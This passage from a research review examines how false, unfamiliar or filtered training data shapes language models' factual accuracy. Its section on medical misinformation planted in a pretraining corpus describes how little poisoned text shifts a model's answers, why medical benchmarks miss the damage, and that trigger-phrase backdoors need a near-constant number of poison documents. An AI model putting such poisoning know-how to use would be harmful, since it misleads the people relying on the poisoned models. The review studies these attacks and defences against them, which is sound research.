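| Own text, claims the classifier accepts | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on random claims from Mistral's own text worked almost as well as training on Wikipedia, although only about 30% of the claims in Mistral's original biographies were supported. Filtering with the classifier also worked better than checking claims against Wikipedia, even though it let more false claims through. On plot summaries, training Llama-2 on accurate Wikipedia text lowered the share of supported claims from 47.4% to 25.8%, while training it on its own text, filtered by the classifier, raised the share to 59.2%.

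Much of the improvement came from the model making fewer claims. Before fine-tuning, a typical Mistral biography had about 19 supported claims and 44 unsupported ones. After fine-tuning on the best training data, it had about eight supported claims and two or three unsupported ones, and the model declined 29% of requests. All the fine-tuned models wrote answers of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain the differences between training sets. The method can't add knowledge, so when the model has no information about a subject, fine-tuning could at best teach it to decline.

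In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) found that cleaning a model's answers helped less than replacing the human-written questions with machine-written ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer questions about a television using passages from its manual. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.908 on a measure of how many of its claims the manual supports. Fine-tuning it on its own answers to 534 human-written questions lowered the score to 0.880. The score was 0.881 when those answers were first corrected by hand, and 0.897 when GPT-4o corrected them.

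Fine-tuning on questions and answers written by Llama-3 and corrected by GPT-4o gave a higher score of 0.921. Adding examples in which the right response was "I don't know" raised it to 0.946. The test had only 50 questions, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, a capable model that already handles the task may gain little from cleaner answers.

### Teaching the facts first

Liu and colleagues found a way to use unfamiliar examples without teaching the model to guess. Their method, Prereq-Tune, adds two small sets of trainable weights to a model. The first set learns the facts the training examples need, from many paraphrased statements. They then freeze it and train the second set to write answers while the first is attached. The model has access to all these facts during this step, so it doesn't need to guess. They then remove the first set, leaving the model with its original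 knowledge and the new skill.

They tested Prereq-Tune on Llama-3-8B using only biographies of people who don't exist. After ordinary fine-tuning on these biographies, 15.4% of the model's claims about real people were correct, compared with 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies. With Prereq-Tune on the fictitious biographies, 45.3% were correct. The Prereq-Tune model gave shorter answers, with 16 claims instead of about 21, but it still did best when they compared models at similar lengths. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was small, from 46.4% to 47.9%.

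To check that the model was using stored facts, Liu and colleagues trained two new versions of the fact weights with conflicting information about the same invented people. About 95% of the time, the model's answers matched whichever version was attached. The second set of weights had apparently learned to output whatever facts the rest of the model stores.

This may explain why familiarity can matter more than truth in fine-tuning. When a training answer matches what the model has stored, the model can predict it by retrieving the stored fact, and training strengthens that retrieval. When it doesn't match, retrieval fails and the model has to guess or memorize something new. Whether the answer is true makes little difference to either process, though truth matters more when the model first stores its facts.

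### Flawed reasoning

Similarity to a model's own writing can also partly make up for errors in reasoning. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model solved 17% of the test problems after training on correct solutions by people, and 23% after training on a larger Gemma model's solutions that reached the right answer.

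They then replaced some or all of the larger model's solutions with deliberately flawed ones from the same model, full of errors such as made-up formulas. With 25% flawed solutions, accuracy was 18%, about the same as with the correct human-written ones. It fell to 14% with half the solutions flawed, 12% with three quarters and 8% with all of them.

The comparison with human solutions makes the model look more tolerant of errors than it was. The 25% mixture scored five points lower than the larger model's unaltered solutions, losing most of their advantage over the human solutions. The human solutions were also a weak benchmark, since the model could already solve 17% of the problems without fine-tuning when its prompt included four worked examples.

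The human solutions may have done poorly partly because they were harder for the model to predict. Its initial loss was 0.86 on them and between 0.55 and 0.59 on the machine-written ones, including the flawed ones. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions, accuracy rose from 17% to 20%.

A wrong final answer is also a poor measure of how useful a solution is for training. Chandra and colleagues examined ten of the larger model's ordinary solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. They found fundamentally flawed reasoning in four of ten solutions with right answers. Training on ordinary solutions with wrong answers gave 19%, better than training on the human solutions.

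Correctness mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Fine-tuning on solutions with right answers gave 36% accuracy, compared with 16% for solutions with wrong answers, although the same model had written both. Fine-tuning on wrong answers can also cause misbehavior well outside the task.

### Differences from pretraining

These datasets are small enough to check in full. The original E2E training set has about 42,000 descriptions, and XSum's has about 204,000 summaries. A description should match its record, and a summary should contain only what its article supports, so a program can check either one without knowing whether the record or article is true.

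Pretraining text has no such standard. The words before a person's birthday rarely contain the information needed to work it out, so by the test Flores and Cohan used, most facts in a corpus would count as unsupported. Deleting them would remove the knowledge that pretraining is meant to provide.

A filter for unfamiliar facts has a similar problem, because every fact is unfamiliar to a model that hasn't yet been trained. In that respect, pretraining resembles the first stage of Prereq-Tune, in which the model learns the facts it will later need to retrieve. The model can learn a false statement at that stage, and later training on familiar material may then teach the model to repeat it.

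## Training on corpora that answer each problem both rightly and wrongly

Pretraining data may contain both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Krestnikov studied this case by training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on mathematics. A program generated 5,000 problems, such as factoring an expression or solving an equation, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. Right and wrong solutions were therefore equally common, so the models could not learn to favor the right ones from frequency alone.

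In some corpora the errors were random. The correct answer to 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* is 2*x* + 15, and a slip in the last step might give 2*x* + 11 or some other wrong answer. In other corpora the errors were coherent, with the same false rule applied to every problem of a given type. Under the rule *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, for example, the answer to the same problem is 2*x* + 5.

### Measuring a preference for the right answer

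Krestnikov's main measure is the correct answer's share of the probability that the model gives to all the candidate answers:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

The sum covers every wrong answer that the error-making program could produce for the problem. If a model only reproduces the corpus's frequencies, the correct answer's share is 50%, whether the other half goes to one wrong answer or is spread over a hundred. A share above 50% means that the model favors the correct answer beyond its frequency in the corpus.

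The more common test compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, which makes the model look better than it is when errors are random. With *N* equally common wrong answers, a model that matches the frequencies in its training data gives the correct answer *N*/(*N* + 1) of the probability in each pair, which is 83% for five wrong answers and 91% for ten. If the test only records which answer is more likely, the model scores 100%.

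With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer a 59.0% share. When the correct answer was compared with only one wrong answer, its share was 77.6%, and it was the more likely of the two in 87.4% of pairs. The one-to-one comparisons overstated the correct answer's lead over 50%, making it three to four times as large (about 28 and 37 points instead of 9).

### Random errors and false rules

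Krestnikov repeated the experiment with a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution but not both. The table shows the correct answer's share by model size.

| Errors | Solutions per problem | 3.5M | 12M | 26M | 86M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Both | 18.6% | 31.6% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| Random | One | 50.2% | 57.6% | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Coherent | One | 47.3% | 49.2% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

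The low figures in the first row don't show that small models prefer falsehoods, because a model that can't do the mathematics gives probability to wrong answers whatever it has read. On a related corpus with no errors, the 3.5M model gave the correct answer a share of only 64%, compared with 99.7% for the 86M model. The smaller models could therefore have a weak preference for the truth that these figures don't reveal. Results from the two corpora agree only at 86M, where they show a modest preference for the truth.

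The models did not prefer correct answers when the false solutions followed coherent rules. When the corpus contained both solutions to each problem, the correct answer's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. It fell short of 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to have a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

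Making errors more common widened the difference. With four random errors for every correct solution, matching frequencies would give the correct answer a 20% share, but the 86M model gave it 36%. When 60% of the solutions were coherent errors, which followed the false rules, the 3.5M model assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair for coherent errors because each problem has only one false solution.

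Krestnikov also had the models write out solutions by always taking the most likely next token. The 86M model solved 53% of the problems after training with random errors and 36% after training with coherent ones. The 3.5M model solved 31% and 21%, respectively. Some of this difference would arise without any preference for the truth, because random errors spread the wrong answers' half of the probability over many answers.

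The result for coherent errors also held on ordinary text. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by consistently replacing each name or other entity with a particular substitute. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text assigned the original paragraph a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

### The compression hypothesis

The paper's title, *Truth as a Compression Artifact*, reflects Krestnikov's original explanation. A correct rule is short, while random errors have to be stored one by one, so a model that compresses its training data should favor the rule. Krestnikov therefore claimed in the first version that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, but has since withdrawn that claim because it depended on pairwise comparisons.

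One test assigned each problem at random to one of several false rules. Increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the 3.5M model's pairwise accuracy from 79% to 90%, but the correct answer's share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The model couldn't predict which rule would apply, so it spread its probability over more wrong answers, and the correct answer more often outscored any one of them. Another test used false rules that stored between one and 64 constants. More constants raised the 86M model's score against a single wrong answer from 56% to 72%, while the correct answer's share fell from 56% to 51%.

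Krestnikov also withdrew the claim that coherent errors fall below chance, which turned out to be an effect of length, and the claim that models of every size prefer the truth.

The rule with one constant was the only coherent error for which the models still somewhat favored the correct answer. The correct answer scored 63% in the 3.5M model and 56% in the 86M model on both the pairwise measure and the share, which agree because the rule gives one wrong answer per problem. Coherence alone therefore doesn't guarantee that models will favor a false answer as much as the correct one, though it isn't clear why this rule did worse than the others.

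### Errors that the model can predict

A later experiment varied how predictable the errors were. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets. In one corpus, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset, so a model could learn the pattern. Other corpora used the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn. For comparison, Krestnikov used random errors and errors calculated from all the numbers in the problem, a rule that no model learned. The table shows the correct answer's share in models with 474 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

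| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 474M | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From all the numbers | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| From three digits | 48.8% | not tested |
| From two digits | 49.2% | not tested |
| From one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By a single rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| No wrong answers | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The one-digit pattern lowered the share from about 55% to about 43%. The calculation counts the same set of possible wrong answers in every row except the single-rule row, so splitting the probability can't explain the change.

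In the 474M model, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern selected. Its share fell below 50% when all answers were counted, because other wrong answers also had some probability. Training may therefore have made the models less sure of the right answer without making them prefer the false one. Still, errors with a pattern the model could learn reduced the correct answer's share more than random errors did.

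### Falsehoods that appear together

Errors in real text can also be predictable because some sources are less reliable than others. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore hypothesize that models track whether the text so far has been true. In the news articles they analyzed, the probability that an event was labeled "certain-false" rose from about 2% to 4% when another event in the same article had that label.

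However, the label marks events that didn't happen, not false statements. In an example from the dataset they used, which Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *MAVEN-FACT*, a driver was "unable to stop in time". The stop is a certain-false event even if the sentence is true. An accurate article about a failed plan could contain many such events.

An experiment with Llama-3-8B gives more direct evidence that models respond to the reliability of the preceding text. Ravfogel and colleagues had the model complete sentences about which language someone speaks. It assigned the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear classifier could distinguish true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy using the model's internal activations. When the researchers shifted the activations toward those of true sentences, the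 correct answer tended to become more likely, even after false sentences.

To see how such a distinction could arise, they trained small transformers on pairs of invented facts. In 99% of the pairs, both facts were correct. A one-layer model memorized the correct facts within about 1,000 training batches, but it took about 7,500 batches to learn to recognize false pairs and become less confident about the second fact when the first was false. It did this by comparing the stated fact with the one it had memorized.

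If large models track reliability in this way, falsehoods in otherwise reliable documents would do more harm than the same statements on an unreliable site. Removing every error could also keep a model from learning to recognize falsehoods. The small transformers learned to recognize false pairs even when 99.9% of the pairs were correct, but not when all of them were.

However, "true" in this experiment only means what the corpus usually states about a subject. If most documents repeat a misconception, a model that learned this way would treat the correction as false.

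### Common misconceptions

People who hold a misconception tend to repeat the same wrong claim, so common misconceptions are a natural example of coherent error. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis.

The best model tested, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided falsehoods on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative.

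Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models repeat more misconceptions because they fit the training text better.

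Another possibility is that the questions were confusing. Lin and colleagues had discarded some questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the remaining ones could have exploited other weaknesses. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models then did better. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. These checks support the explanation that the models were imitating their training text, though they don't establish how often each misconception appeared there.

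The trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), an update by the benchmark's developers, reports that the most capable models now often score highest and that even base models seem to improve with size. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that later training accounts for much of the improvement. Newer base models were also trained on different data from older ones, so size may not be the reason they do better.

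TruthfulQA is still a standard test, but high scores can be misleading. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) describes a simple decision tree that could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The developers replaced that version with one that pairs a right answer with a wrong one, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with it in *Judging by the Cover*. Their classifier correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers as right or wrong using only six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and number of negations. They released a subset of 476 questions on which these features are almost useless.

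*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) also suggests that models don't simply adopt popular beliefs. Koopman and Zuccon asked four models whether 50 statements were true, including that we use only 10% of our brains. The models accepted 8% to 24% of them, compared with 51% and 63% in two sets of human results. Every statement was a myth, so a model inclined to answer "false" would do well without knowing anything about psychology. Prefacing a myth with "I truly believe" generally made the models more likely to accept it.

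Koopman and Zuccon could not determine why the models did better than people. The models' training text may have contained more refutations of the myths than endorsements. If so, a model that favored the more frequent claim would reject the myths even though they were common among people.

### Which errors to remove

Which errors are best to remove depends partly on how the model chooses its answer. Suppose a corpus states a fact correctly 40 times, repeats one falsehood 45 times and contains 45 other wrong statements, each appearing once. A model that matches these frequencies and always gives its most likely answer will repeat the falsehood. Deleting six copies of the falsehood fixes this, but deleting all 45 other errors does not. If the model samples its answers instead, it gives the right one 31% of the time. Deleting either set of 45 raises that to 47%, so in this case an error that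 appears once does as much harm as one copy of the repeated falsehood.

Krestnikov's models did somewhat better than frequency matching when errors were random, but no better for most false rules. Cleaning should therefore start with falsehoods that many documents repeat and errors that follow a pattern, such as those from a faulty conversion formula. Planted falsehoods may also belong in this group, since whoever plants them usually wants to promote one claim. Scattered mistakes about a well-covered fact matter less, but if the corpus mentions a fact only once or twice, even one mistake can equal or outnumber the correct statements.

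Repeated falsehoods are also harder to detect. Krestnikov points out that consistent errors would evade filters that detect errors by their diversity. A program that kept the majority answer would keep a widespread misconception and delete the corrections. Deleting every document that mentions the misconception would also remove the refutations, which may be what teaches a model to reject it. Removing a misconception therefore requires a reliable outside source and a way to distinguish documents that assert it from those that refute it.

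## Medical misinformation planted in a pretraining corpus

Planted misinformation is usually coherent, and it is convenient to study because researchers know exactly how much false text they added. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of how little misinformation it takes to change a model's answers. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a public corpus of web pages, books, research papers and other text, with machine-written medical articles that contradicted accepted practice, then trained language models from scratch on the altered corpus.

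### How little false text was enough

The experiment covered 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of The Pile's documents mention these topics, according to TechSpot, a technology news site. Most mentions are in research papers and abstracts from PubMed, but many are on web pages that nobody had checked.

Alber and colleagues first trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters each. One learned from the original text. For the other six, false articles about one of the three fields made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. Each field had about 50,000 false articles averaging 600 tokens, so a model trained on the 1% mixture saw each article about ten times. TechSpot reports that the six models gave more harmful answers about both the targeted topics and unrelated medical subjects. The harmful answers on unrelated subjects look like generalization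 errors, and leaving out the false articles would have prevented them too.

The next models had 4 billion parameters and were trained on about 100 billion tokens, with a much smaller share of false text. To measure harm, Alber and colleagues had the models continue short prompts, such as the name of a vaccine followed by "may cause", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, describe this as a blinded clinical review, meaning the reviewers did not know which model had written a passage.

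The smallest share of misinformation that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%, or one million tokens in 100 billion, from 2,000 articles, all about vaccines. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper as reporting a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content". Carew, a physician who summarized the study for other doctors, gives the P value as 0.038. If the false articles had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about once in 26 experiments. That is fairly weak evidence for the exact threshold, though the effects of larger shares make it more believable.

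The 4.8% increase is almost certainly in percentage points. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers were wrong at this level, so a relative increase of 4.8% would be only about a third of a point. Detecting that would take tens of thousands of passages, not hundreds. The rate of harmful answers therefore probably rose from 2–3% to a little over 7%. On these figures, removing the planted articles would have prevented about two thirds of the harmful answers, but not the rest, because a model trained on the unaltered Pile also gives some.

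### Share of the corpus and share of the topic

One token in 100,000 seems too little to matter, but most of the other 99,999 have nothing to do with vaccines. When a model predicts how a sentence about vaccine side effects continues, it depends mainly on what the corpus said about vaccines. The false share of the text on that topic is therefore more informative than the false share of the corpus. With *F* false tokens and *A* accurate tokens on a topic, it is:

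$$\text{share within the topic}=\frac{F}{F+A}$$

Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains one million false tokens about a topic and two million accurate ones. The false text is 0.001% of the corpus but a third of the text on that topic. If there were 200 million accurate tokens, it would be 0.5% of the text on the topic, and if there were 200,000, it would be 83%. Adding a trillion tokens on unrelated subjects would shrink the false share of the corpus but leave the share within the topic unchanged.

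Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, found documents supporting disputed medical claims in ordinary web text. For each of 12 claims, they estimated how many documents in several public corpora support it, and what share these make up of the documents that take a side. In Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, about 330 documents support the claim that magnet therapy helps arthritis, and about the same number support the claim that vaccines contain microchips. But supporting documents make up 66% of those that take a side on magnet therapy and only 4% of those that take a side on microchips.

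The models' answers differed accordingly. When asked directly, all four general models denied that there was any evidence of microchips in vaccines, but none of the three models with public training corpora denied the claim about magnets. For two of those three, Jia and colleagues found that false answers correlated more strongly with the share of supporting documents than with their number. Twelve claims are too few to estimate the relationship precisely.

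Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, directly varied the share of false statements within a topic. They took finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued pretraining them on text about 52 subjects. A set proportion of the statements gave one particular wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

| False share of the text on these subjects | Answers that repeated the falsehood |
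|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

Typically, 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither the right answer nor the planted one. Excluding those, planted answers make up roughly 7% to 14% of the rest in the first row and 36% to 51% in the second. The models therefore nearly matched the frequencies in the new text, although they had presumably seen the right answers many times in their original training. The change was often sudden. When all the new statements were false, the models began to shift after about 100,000 tokens.

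Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied planted text that teaches a model to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they found that the number of such documents can matter more than their percentage of the corpus.

### Why medical benchmarks missed the damage

Alber and colleagues found that the corrupted models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. All five used multiple-choice or yes/no/maybe questions, and they ranged in size from 265 questions on professional medicine to 4,183 from Indian medical entrance exams.

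Such tests cover all of medicine, so few of their questions concern any one topic. MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, has 1,273 questions in its English test set. If 13 of them were about vaccines, and false articles made a model get four more of those wrong, its score would fall by 0.3 percentage points. The standard error of a score on a test of that size is more than one point. A small model may also do little better than guessing on exam questions, so its score has little room to fall. A multiple-choice question can reveal a false belief only if one of the options expresses it, whereas the reviewers read whatever the models wrote.

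Tian and Rizoiu found the same problem on a much larger test. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and tested it on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Its accuracy fell 4.4 points, but a copy trained on true statements in the same format lost nearly as much, and the 0.3-point difference between them was within the range of chance. In related runs, the same model preferred the planted capital to the real one in 99.6% of direct tests. A general benchmark therefore gives almost no sign of targeted falsehoods, even when a model has learned them nearly perfectly.

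Asking about the planted fact is a much better test, but it can still miss some of the effect. Tian and Rizoiu also used the models in a game. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities, and a fixed rule uses the answers to choose one of eight cities. In one set of runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, false training changed 18 choices from the right capital to the planted one. In 12 of these cases, the model still got the fact right when tested directly. False training had moved the model toward the planted answer, but not far enough to change which answer it ranked first.

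### Checking answers instead of training text

Alber and colleagues tried three ways to repair a corrupted model without retraining it from scratch. They told it to follow the best medical evidence, gave it a relevant PubMed abstract with each prompt, and fine-tuned it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful answers. They caution that their models had no training in following instructions, so an assistant with that training might respond better.

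Their other approach leaves the model as it is and checks what it writes. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two concepts and a relation between them, such as "appendicitis, may be treated by, appendectomy". Theirs had 416,302 such entries, which a program had extracted from PubMed. The check works as follows:

1. GPT-4 finds the medical claims in a passage and rewrites each one as two concepts and a relation.
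2. A small language model matches these to the closest terms in the graph, so that "lung cancer" leads to "lung carcinoma".
3. The program looks for the claim in the graph and flags it if there is no such entry.
4. If the claim contains a negation, the program reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph has no entry that says aspirin treats it.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The precision is high partly because most of the test passages were harmful. The recall, the precision and the reported accuracy of 78.1% together imply that about 715 of every 1,000 passages were harmful, and that the check flagged about 657 of those. It also flagged about 161 of the 285 harmless passages, more than half. If only 7% of a model's answers were harmful, the same check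 would flag about 64 harmful answers and 525 harmless ones in every 1,000, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

Unlike cleaning the corpus, an output check works regardless of where a false claim came from. It can catch an invented drug interaction as easily as one copied from a web page. But it has to run on every answer, can use only the facts in its graph, and doesn't make the model itself more accurate.

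Wrongly flagging a training document also does more harm than wrongly flagging an answer, because it removes the document's contents from what the model learns instead of withholding a single answer. If the check did as badly on training documents as on the test passages, using it to clean a corpus would delete more than half of the accurate medical text.

### Planted text and ordinary errors

The million false tokens had a large effect partly because they were all about vaccines. If they had been spread evenly over 1,000 topics with two million accurate tokens each, they would have made up only 0.05% of the text on each topic. Ordinary mistakes are also less coherent, so removing a million tokens of scattered mistakes would probably prevent far fewer false answers than removing the planted articles.

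But some falsehoods are just as concentrated in ordinary web text. Jia and colleagues estimate that 46,000 documents in Dolma support the claim that vaccines cause autism. If those documents average 500 tokens, they make up 0.001% of the corpus, the same share as the misinformation that Alber and colleagues planted. However, more documents in Dolma refute the claim than support it.

Tian and Rizoiu tested the effect of removing or correcting real misinformation of this kind. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires, out of 183 who faced legal action over fires. Tian and Rizoiu continued training a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, corrected versions or neutral text, three times each. They then asked the resulting models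 for summaries and briefings about the fires.

Arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the misleading posts, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed most of them. In a further experiment, the training passages gave the correct number, 24, but described the charges as arrests for arson. After this training, 58% of answers still contained the claim of arrests. Correcting only the figures in a document can therefore leave its main falsehood in place.

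Removing the misleading posts and correcting them prevented the arson story about equally well, but correction gave models a more accurate idea of how many people police had charged. By the end of training, no model gave the right number when Tian and Rizoiu asked for it. They then checked whether each answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100, since the true figure is below both. Answers were wrong in 86 of 96 checks after training on the misleading posts, 68 after training on neutral text instead, and 48 after training on the corrected posts. Models trained on neutral text still had to guess the number, and they often answered 133, although they had not seen the posts in this training.

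## Filtering Common Crawl for quality

Tian and Rizoiu could correct their bushfire posts because they knew the police figures. No one can check every claim in trillions of words of web text, so developers clean it with quality filters. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) groups factual inaccuracies with grammatical errors and formatting problems as low-quality data, and lists factual hallucinations among the effects of such data. Filters can detect bad grammar and formatting, but they can't detect false claims that are well written.

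### What the filters measure

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, describe a typical pipeline of simple rules:

1. Drop pages by web address, using a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. The targets are mainly fraudulent and adult sites. This step also drops Wikipedia and arXiv, because developers usually add those separately.
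2. Extract the main text of each page, leaving out menus, headers and ads.
3. Estimate the language of each document and keep those that are clearly English. About 48% of the original documents remain.
4. Drop documents that repeat too many lines, paragraphs or phrases, or that have an unusual length or too many symbols.
5. Delete leftover lines such as "3 likes", and drop the whole document if they make up more than 5% of it. About 23% of the documents remain.
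6. Remove duplicates, which leaves a little over 10%.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a dataset called DCLM-Baseline by applying similar rules and then a quality classifier. They trained the classifier on about 200,000 examples of good text and as many random documents that had passed the earlier rules. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with responses, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier uses only words and pairs of adjacent words as features. They scored every document with it and kept the top 10%.

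None of these steps checks a fact. The list of blocked domains comes closest, since it covers fraudulent sites. The classifier doesn't select for accuracy either. Wikipedia is probably more accurate than Reddit, but when Li, Fang and colleagues used Wikipedia as the good examples, their model averaged 35.7 on 22 benchmark tasks, compared with 41.0 for the Reddit posts and instructions. (On this scale, guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.)

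Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what such a classifier measures. If it is as accurate as possible, the score of a document *x* is:

$$s(x)=\frac{P_{\text{good}}(x)}{P_{\text{good}}(x)+P_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

Here *P*<sub>good</sub> is how likely the document is among the good examples, and *P*<sub>web</sub> is how likely it is in ordinary web text. A document that is five times as likely among the good examples as in ordinary web text scores 5/6, or 0.83, whether or not it is true. A friendly article claiming that we use only 10% of our brains could easily score higher than a neurology paper that refutes it.

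Nait Saada and colleagues also trained models with 350 million parameters on text selected by such classifiers. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with most sets of good examples, very strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the good examples, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. This happens because a document scores higher for being unlike ordinary web text as well as for resembling the good examples. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that "quality" in this sense is close to similarity of style or subject.

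Newer filters have a language model judge the documents, which takes too much compute to do for every page. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) group similar documents into clusters and have the model judge only a sample from each. If the sample is nearly all good or nearly all bad, their program keeps or drops the whole cluster. Otherwise, it splits the cluster and samples again. Models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters had better average benchmark results when trained on the filtered text than on a random selection of the same size. But the judging model was prompted to assess a document's educational value, not its truth. A page that repeats a myth is also likely to be in the same cluster as accurate pages on the subject, so the program would probably keep or drop them together.

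### Training on unfiltered text

Mohri and colleagues tested whether web text needs filtering. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five filters to it separately, and trained models from scratch on each version. The token counts below are calculated from the shares they report.

| Training text | Share kept | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 670 million |
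| Common-word filter | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition filter | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English filter | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

The experiments used models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They varied how long each model trained, often with many passes over the same text, and compared the best results from each version.

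With little computing power, unfiltered text gave the worst results. The 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better on it than on four of the five filtered versions. With enough training, however, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions. To check whether DCLM-Baseline did worse only because it had so little text, 14 million tokens, Mohri and colleagues tested it again with 100 million, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. Unfiltered text still gave better results.

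They measured loss on three other collections: C4 (filtered web text), FineWeb-Edu (educational pages) and Cosmopedia (machine-written text). All three are cleaner than raw web text, so familiarity with junk can't explain the result. They also tested the models on simple questions about physical situations, school science and social situations. Those results were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

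None of these tests measures confabulation. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens don't depend on knowing a particular fact, so a model's loss can fall while its false answers become no rarer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, saw something like this in the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan 2 model. They tested 11 versions saved between 0.2 and 2.4 trillion tokens of pretraining. Benchmark accuracy improved with more training, but the hallucination rate went up and down. It fell overall on questions about biomedicine and science, and tended to rise on finance and education.

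Filtering is still useful when there is only enough computing power to train on a small part of the web. In one comparison, Li, Fang and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens each. Adding the quality classifier to the RefinedWeb rules raised the average benchmark score from 27.5 to 30.2.

The computing needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text also grows quickly with the size of the corpus. Mohri and colleagues found that, for a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text outperformed RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three through 2 billion tokens, and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

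From these results, they projected how much computation it would take before training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection beat training on only the part that passes the RefinedWeb rules. They made the projection once with training tokens per parameter fixed at 600 and once with the number of passes fixed at four. Both gave about $10^{30}$ floating-point operations (individual calculations), which is about 2,000 times the $5\times10^{26}$ they cite for the largest pretraining runs. They also mention a forecast that runs will reach $10^{29}$ by 2030. The projection is very uncertain because it extends results from at most 10 billion tokens to a corpus 24,000 times larger.

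### Junk text and memory for facts

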